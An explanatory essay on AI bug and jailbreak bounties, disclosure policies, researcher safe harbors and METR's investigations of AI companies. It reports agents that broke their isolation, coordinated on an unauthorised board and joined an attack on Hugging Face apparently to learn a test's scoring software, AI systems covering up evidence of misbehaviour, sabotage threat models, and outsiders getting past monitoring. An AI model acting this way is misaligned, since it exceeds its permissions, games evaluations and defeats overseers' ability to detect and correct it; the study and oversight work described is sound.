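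OpenAI raised its payments for security flaws in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000, before bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives an example of the largest payment, $171,925. OpenAI multiplies $100,000 by 1.30 for a flaw in a new feature, by 1.15 for a good report, and by another 1.15 for a researcher in the top loyalty tier. Before the increase, researchers at the firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

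Triage has become much harder since people began using AI agents to find flaws and report them. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports at 15 times their 2023 level and the average report at three times its former length. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its open-source software because the vast majority of the automated ones were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had closed their bounty in January. Intel dropped cash rewards in September, according to 24tv.ua's *Пользователи сами виноваты*.

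AI also finds plenty of real flaws. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update, began using an AI model to look for flaws in about April, and fixed 966 in its September update. A company that can find flaws that quickly may care more about getting reports it can trust than about getting many of them, and OpenAI's bonuses for quality and loyalty fit that aim. The flood of reports makes it harder for outsiders to interpret a bounty that yields few confirmed flaws, because an overwhelmed triage team may have rejected a real flaw along with the false ones.

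### What counts as a flaw in an AI model

An engineer with a good report on a software bug can usually reproduce the failure, trace it to particular lines of code and change them. A language model may give a harmful answer once and refuse the same request a minute later, and nobody can trace the harmful answer to particular lines of code. Companies disagree about whether to accept reports of such answers.

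*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle vulnerability reports from outsiders. About 40% offered money, 16% had a formal programme without payment, and 36% had no public channel. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies listed some common kinds of AI flaw as eligible or excluded.

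| Kind of flaw | Listed as eligible | Listed as excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions slipped into the model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that would also count as flaws in ordinary software, or that threaten the companies' own property. They give various reasons for excluding other flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that preventing all jailbreaks may not be feasible. Meta excluded problems it could not consistently reproduce, and OpenAI excluded some it could not fix directly.

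These rules make sense for a security team that wants to pay for problems it can fix. But a jailbreak can harm people outside the conversation if the answer helps someone make a weapon, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have set up separate bounties for such jailbreaks. The rules also exclude much of what goes wrong in practice. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, while the companies concentrated on technical flaws.

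Some security specialists think people exaggerate the difference between AI flaws and software bugs. Freedom to Tinker reports that Casey Ellis, who founded the bounty platform Bugcrowd, told a 2024 workshop that finding one is very similar to finding the other. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University said that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the flaws she had seen in AI systems. Such practices may prevent flaws in the software around a model, but they don't help much with the model's own answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, pointed out at the same workshop that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes it hard to identify how a harm came about and therefore to prevent it.

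Bias is even harder to report, because a single unfair answer may be due to chance. The person reporting it has to show a pattern across many answers and explain whom it harms.

### What the programmes have found

Twitter ran one of the first bias bounties in the summer of 2021. It released the code for its automatic photo-cropping software and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence of harm. The winner showed that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Because he had the code, he could run systematic comparisons more thoroughly than participants in most later contests could.

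In August 2023, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from several companies misbehave. Sessions lasted 50 minutes, so the exercise totaled roughly 1,800 hours of attacks if each person took part once. It covered a wide range of faults, from factual errors to discrimination. Many participants were new to the work, which added variety but meant that few had time to develop a difficult attack.

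In 2025, Gray Swan ran a far larger contest with AISI, in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. This rate doesn't predict how often an agent will fail in ordinary use, because participants could repeat whatever worked. Those agents are now out of date, but Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-6 Astra in 2026 show that outsiders can still sometimes get past a leading model's defences.

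The bounties on biological and chemical safeguards ask for something more specific, a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. The companies' announcements and terms give these details:

| Programme | Task | Top prize | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype safeguards, before February 2025 | Ten questions | $15,000 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
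| Anthropic, public demo, February 2025 | Eight questions | $20,000 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four winners, $55,000 paid |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Ten questions | $25,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, continuing programme, March 2026 | A confidential set of questions | $35,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
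| OpenAI, continuing programme, July 2026 | A confidential challenge | $50,000 | Not stated | Not stated |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. In the first bounty, participants spent up to two months attacking a prototype, and nobody got it to answer all ten questions with one method. However, the prototype refused so many harmless questions and used so much computing power that it was impractical for a product.

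Anthropic then improved the filters and opened a demo to the public for a week. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic had announced prizes on the third day, which may have attracted stronger attackers, though the winners may just have needed the time. Anthropic judged that one participant had found a universal jailbreak and that another's jailbreak was borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two used methods that were not universal. Anthropic paid $25,000 more than the $30,000 it had promised, so that all four received something.

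Even deciding whether an attack had worked was difficult. Claude graded each answer by comparing it with the answer of a model without safeguards. The grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on one question. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have got a different result on a second run, and regraded the attempts of two people who had narrowly failed. A contest with a large prize needs an appeal process of this kind, because a grading error could otherwise deny a participant the money.

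Much less information is available about later programmes. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then raised the limit to $35,000. OpenAI's series began with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) added a $10,000 prize for the first team to answer all ten questions with several jailbreaks. When OpenAI (2026) doubled the main prize in July and made the programme permanent, it did not report whether anyone had won an earlier round. OpenAI also has a separate bounty for other safety flaws.

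Google's bounties are the largest here by money paid. The company paid a record $17.1 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, 24tv.ua reports, an average of at most about $24,000 each. That total covers all kinds of security flaws and doesn't show how much went to AI flaws. Google also has a dedicated channel for reports of abuse, including abuse of its AI products, and grades these reports by probable impact and likelihood.

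### When nobody claims the prize

The unclaimed prize in Anthropic's first bounty sets only a loose limit on how easily the system could be broken. If every hour of work had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the 3/n bound would apply to hours as it does to trials, and 3,000 hours without success would give a 95% upper limit of one success per 1,000 hours. Five people working full-time would put in 1,000 hours in five weeks. The result is therefore consistent with a system that almost nobody can break, but also with one that a small, determined group could break in little more than a month.

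The public demo fell within that limit, with one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or two if the borderline case counts. Anthropic points out that the demo was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the week, but in normal operation it could investigate persistent attackers and close gaps as they appear.

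The calculation assumes that everyone who finds a jailbreak reports it. If only half would, 3,000 hours without a report count as only 1,500 hours of search, and the limit rises to one success per 500 hours. If one finder in ten would report, it rises to one per 100 hours, and five people could work that many hours in a week.

How many people report a jailbreak they find depends partly on what else they could do with it. Many researchers would refuse to sell one to a criminal at any price. But suppose a criminal offers $60,000, and the finder thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the buyer won't pay. Leaving aside conscience and the risk of prison, the offer is worth $40,000. That is more than Anthropic's original prize of $15,000 and its current $35,000, but less than OpenAI's $50,000. A bigger prize can compete with such an offer, but it won't attract a report from someone who wants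 to use the jailbreak to build a weapon, because the company would try to fix the flaw once it was reported.

An honest finder may also wait for a higher prize, at the risk that somebody else reports the flaw first. Anthropic's prize limit has more than doubled since the first bounty, and OpenAI's prize doubled within three months. OpenAI's security bounty reduces the incentive to wait, because OpenAI applied its November 2026 increase to reports still awaiting payment and topped up awards from the previous 30 days.

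A low prize keeps some people from trying. At one success per 3,700 hours, a $15,000 prize pays an average of about $4 an hour, and a $50,000 prize about $14. Skilled attackers would need fewer hours, and some take part for the challenge or the reputation, but many could earn more from ordinary security work. An unclaimed prize is therefore most informative when the company also publishes how many people tried, how experienced they were and how long they spent.

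### What the public gets to see

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, and the hours and prizes give a rough idea of how much time and money it takes to find one. These results do not show that the company has removed every flaw. A bounty also reveals little about how the company is run, because participants see only the model's answers.

Bounty programmes can restrict participants from publishing what they find. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) may disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to publish anything else, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to earn money. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a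 non-disclosure agreement. A participant who thinks the company wrongly rejected a serious flaw therefore can't show the evidence to anyone else.

There is a good argument for some secrecy here. A published method for getting biological weapons advice could help criminals, and a method that works on one company's model often works on another's, so fixing the first model doesn't make publication safe. With ordinary software, by contrast, a complete fix usually makes the old attack useless. Google will automatically publish reports submitted on or after December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix. Researchers can remain anonymous and suggest what to remove.

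This argument for secrecy applies to methods and test questions but not to totals. In February 2025, Anthropic published totals for participants, hours, winners and payments without revealing the forbidden questions. If Anthropic and OpenAI published these totals for each round of their current programmes, outsiders could at least see whether universal jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. They would still have to trust each company's count of valid reports, though an independent judge could check that count under the same secrecy.

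### Researchers without an invitation

Both companies select the participants in their biological bounties. Other researchers can test the public product with an ordinary account, but this may break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited much of the work, such as jailbreaking, needed to find sensitive flaws. The companies could close the account of a researcher who broke these terms, or sue.

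Researchers had reason to take the first threat seriously. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the accounts of an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing work, without warning or explanation. Replacing them cost him hundreds of dollars.

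The legal threat was more speculative. A US company might argue that a researcher had accessed its computers without authorisation or bypassed technical protections on copyrighted material. Security researchers have faced both kinds of claim. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover researchers looking for bias or dangerous advice.

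Longpre and colleagues believe these risks push researchers towards safer subjects or make them share results only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with such research, so it can't show how many others gave up. They also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. An unclear rule can discourage people even if the company seldom uses it, because a researcher who loses an account may also lose access for unrelated work.

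The paper proposes two voluntary promises by AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue researchers who follow its published rules for testing and reporting, and would waive the terms of service that conflict with their work. If somebody else sued, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, offer an appeal if it did, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect privacy and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days.

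One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals could claim to be researchers too. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, and that somebody who used a jailbreak to cause harm would fail the test afterwards. This works well for legal protection, since a court case comes after the event. It is less convincing for account bans, because a company that sees someone asking about pathogens has to decide at once whether to ban them. The paper also suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access. This works better for account bans because the company could tell approved researchers apart from other users, though it could still limit access by accepting few partners.

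In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counts as good faith, and Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change. Researchers have little protection if a company can withdraw it after reading an embarrassing result. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, either. A tester who gets a model to produce images of child abuse may commit a crime even if the purpose is to report the fault, so governments would have to create an exception for such testing.

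### What companies have adopted since 2024

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI summarised the 2024 result by saying that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbor to some model safety research after seeing a draft of the paper, though the wording left doubt about what it covered. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had some safe harbor clause by August 2025, compared with 18% of the others. That is progress in written policy, but the clauses vary widely in strength. For example, a clause limited to security flaws wouldn't protect someone who showed that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

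In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for Anthropic and many other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if others sue them. It covers attempts to get round safety measures as well as studies of unintended output, which HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research did not address. CyberScoop reports that adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne page.

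This comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. But companies choose whether to adopt it, even if they are HackerOne customers, and it protects research only on systems that the adopter owns or controls. A researcher who tests a shop's chatbot might have the shop's permission but not that of the developer whose model the chatbot uses. HackerOne's announcement also doesn't mention account suspensions or appeals.

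Anthropic gives accepted bounty participants free access to a special copy of its latest model and filters, which they are authorised to attack. In effect, this is a technical safe harbour, but participants give up the right to publish their findings in return. Researchers outside the programme may be free to publish but could lose their accounts. Few people have both secure access and the right to publish, although their findings would be the most useful to the public.

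### Getting a report to everyone affected

A researcher who finds a flaw still has to work out whom to tell. In cybersecurity the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder warns the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. With AI, a fault in one developer's model can affect every company with a product built on it, and similar faults may exist in rival models. Freedom to Tinker reports that Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that he had no standard procedure for such cases and that his practice was to write a paper and post it online.

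Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) outlines its three parts: a standard form for reports, the two safe harbors, and a coordination centre that would pass reports to the companies affected and keep a public record of what they did. The record would let anyone check whether a company had dealt with a flaw, which today's bounties do not. The centre would need a rule for when to publish flaws that have no complete fix. If it waited for one, it might never publish, but if it published by a fixed deadline, it could release an attack that still works.

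The project has since produced a reporting tool called FLARE-AI. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, compared 12 existing systems and found that they collected different information and did not share reports with one another. A careful researcher warning a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in all the forms. With FLARE-AI, the researcher answers a single set of six to about 30 questions and chooses who receives the report. The first step covers child abuse material, so that the tool can direct the reporter to the authorities without accepting the images.

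Anthropic and Google advised on the tool's design, but when it launched in July 2026 it was still a demo and delivered reports to only a few organisations. It makes reporting easier but doesn't oblige anyone to respond. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers warned several companies about one flaw that affected all their language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the flaw by the time the results were written up.

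## Investigations by outsiders with access to company records

Since 2025, a few AI companies have let outsiders see some internal records, for one investigation at a time, whereas bounty hunters see only a model's answers. METR took part in all four of the investigations below. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for such work, though companies give it free tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for model use).

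### Anthropic's report on sabotage

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic drafted a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic asked METR to judge the argument.

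METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal Anthropic material. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of the risk report and its planned redactions. METR also read a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for autonomy. It then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published the review on October 28, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

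METR's questions led to at least one correction. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

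METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but had doubts about the company's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be a complex task, since training could leave a model with a habit of never mentioning it. A model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable than the company claimed. Anthropic also had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, a difficulty that probably depends on the company's own precautions.

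METR was also unimpressed by the auditing games that Anthropic cited, in which human teams and AI agents had found a planted fault. It thought the fault was so broad and easy to trigger that auditors could be expected to catch it, especially if they could search the training data, and that their success was weak evidence that they would catch subtler faults.

These doubts did not change METR's conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. That reasoning gets weaker as models improve. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests.

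Anthropic made fairly small redactions to the 2025 report, covering how it filters data, how it trains models and how its models differ. METR read both versions, called the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public text marked each one. This gave readers an outsider's assurance that the redactions did not hide a major weakness. But METR could not verify one important redacted item, Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes.

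### Four companies at once

METR then expanded its assessments from single models to whole companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI and to combine the results into public reports on the industry.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered February and March 2026 and came out on May 19. The aggregator Backlist outlines the procedure in its copy of METR's announcements, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could also read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about how well the companies controlled their agents. It organised the evidence by means (what harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance).

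METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. The companies had no editorial control over the public report. In it, METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started running on a small scale without permission.

Under these terms, a company could not soften METR's judgement but could remove the facts that supported it. If all four companies had withheld the same kind of evidence, METR could still have stated its conclusion, but readers could not have checked it.

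Outsiders can directly test one part of the problem, whether a company would notice a misbehaving agent. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its staff to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities, and METR and Redwood Research later found several new ones at OpenAI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

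On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents, whose hacking abilities it had been testing, were probably responsible. On August 26, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the incident. METR and Redwood therefore had little more than five weeks to investigate, and METR called its investigation "brief".

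METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked more than to steal the answers.

METR's outside account adds most on the agents' motive. Anyone with the same logs could check OpenAI's count of agents and messages, but motive is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer. If the agents had been trying to score well, the fault might lie in how OpenAI rewards its models; an attempt to escape or cause damage would have been more alarming. A sceptic has little reason to accept a comforting answer from OpenAI alone. METR's judgement deserves more weight, but it still depends partly on the agents' written reasoning.

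METR lists the investigation among the work for which it accepts no compensation, but it still needed OpenAI's cooperation to see what had happened inside the test. In a post on July 28, METR had set out the questions an outside investigation of misbehaving agents should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share their findings. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security equipment. Logs that the agents could have altered are of little use to an investigator who arrives weeks later.

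On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, also shared the findings with the US Senate in written testimony about the attack and similar risks across the industry.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The most ambitious investigation examined whether AI was speeding up AI development. If it is, each new model could help produce the next one sooner, and companies and governments would have less time to prepare. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold if AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to continue.

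Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026. That is roughly half a year of work for one person. METR used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data.

METR had unusually wide access. Its list, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic turned down a few of its requests for data.

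METR published its main conclusion on November 5. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence behind this includes several different estimates:

| What the estimate measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
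| Growth in Anthropic's models' test scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own published figure, before METR added newer unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |

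The test scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. A speed-up on this index is the recent growth rate divided by the earlier one, so an unusually low earlier rate inflates it. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would be 1.9. If the normal earlier rate was actually 13 points, it would be only about 1.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, and that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

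The estimate of 1.4 times for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

Staff estimates are a poor guide to the speed of the whole company. They came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling of the company's overall speed. If AI makes half of the work on a new model 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster.

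METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, a company whose pace had doubled would have sped up by only 20% without AI. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was told that researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, and it saw only early signs of AI making important contributions alone.

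METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of significant ones, but it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

Anthropic's published figure for the speed-up was 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR included the unreleased models it had access to. An outsider with only the public models could have used the same method and still underestimated the speed-up.

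In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of progress at the old rate, which is too little to measure. The public statement was accurate, but it made the factor-of-two threshold seem further away than Anthropic's staff believed it was.

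METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

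On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not publish the forecasts. The timing doesn't show whether METR's report, released five days earlier, changed Anthropic's mind, because Anthropic had its own data and had warned in an earlier filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

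### Trusting the evidence or trusting METR

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to say that evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

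Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

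The safety argument for redaction is reasonable, because evidence about why research has sped up also shows how to speed it up. A company acting in good faith might well redact the most informative parts. But the same passages would help Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to remove them even if it cared nothing about safety. Readers can't tell how much of the missing text either reason would justify removing.

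The wording of an agreement is a poor guide to how much the public will see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) reported on another part of the August document. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire METR review, but it removed nothing. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so it probably contained much less that a competitor could use.

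Because the data and the method are redacted, sceptical readers can't recalculate the speed-up or challenge METR's choices, and have to decide whether to believe METR. The published report allows some argument about the test scores, but much less about the cause of the speed-up or possible bottlenecks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

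There are good reasons to trust METR here. It accepted no payment, criticised Anthropic's public report and disclosed its own doubts. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that its expectations shaped the result.

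But even an honest report from METR depends on the quality of what Anthropic gave it. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. They were probably the best people to ask, but METR had few ways to find out what they had overlooked. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for its next investigation. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because a finding of rapid progress could attract investors to its share sale but also embarrass the company, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

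METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. thezvi reads METR as implying that this evidence would make the case stronger, but a reader who can't see it should probably be less certain of the estimate, without moving it up or down.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had objected to this kind of reliance before the study came out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because the science of losing control of AI is young and has no settled methods. Investors can rely on a financial audit without seeing the ledgers partly because accountants have agreed rules for what to check. Nobody has such rules for measuring how much AI speeds up research, and if the evidence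 stays secret, other researchers can't find out which method is best.

Some compromises would help without giving competitors useful details. A second team could read all 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own estimate, which would at least test METR's judgement, though not Anthropic's data. thezvi wants Congress to demand the full report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that a separate agreement, announced in October 2026, lets METR publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

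### Companies that agreed to be studied

All four investigations needed a company's cooperation, so they provide little evidence about companies that would refuse. Suppose an industry has five careful and five careless companies, and four of the careful ones but only one of the careless ones let investigators in. The investigators would find that 80% of the companies they visited were careful, when the true share across the industry is 50%.

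The problem affects favorable findings more than unfavorable ones. When METR finds a weakness in a company's monitoring, the weakness is real regardless of why the company invited METR to investigate. It is also a reason to suspect similar weaknesses at companies that have never allowed an outside investigation. But METR's agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of sabotage is no evidence that another developer's models pose a low risk.

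Companies also influence when an investigation happens and what it covers. McCandlish says Anthropic started the process that led to METR's acceleration study earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep speeding up. OpenAI had less choice about the timing in July, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. A company can more easily avoid an outside investigation when its failures stay inside its own systems, because nobody else knows about them.

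Case reports also can't show how much investigations improve safety overall. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its sabotage report, which is good evidence that a review can improve a document. To learn whether investigated companies go on to have fewer accidents, researchers would need to compare them with similar companies that weren't investigated, which would be very hard with so few leading developers.

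These cases also don't show how much METR missed because, unlike in the auditing games, nobody has a list of the errors in Anthropic's or OpenAI's records. Interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, as METR planned, was one way to look for such errors, but METR could hardly have found many of them in a single interview.

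## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Outside investigators often have too little time to find out what a company has overlooked. The three researchers who examined OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at its offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) To cover all 70,000 of the agents' messages and files in that time, each researcher would have had to read about 3,900 a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

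An embedded evaluator is a third-party assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff, and can therefore follow up a suspicion over weeks or months. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in such evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need such access because tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

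Publication was a sticking point in the negotiations that followed. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators might take information to rivals.

### Six agreements

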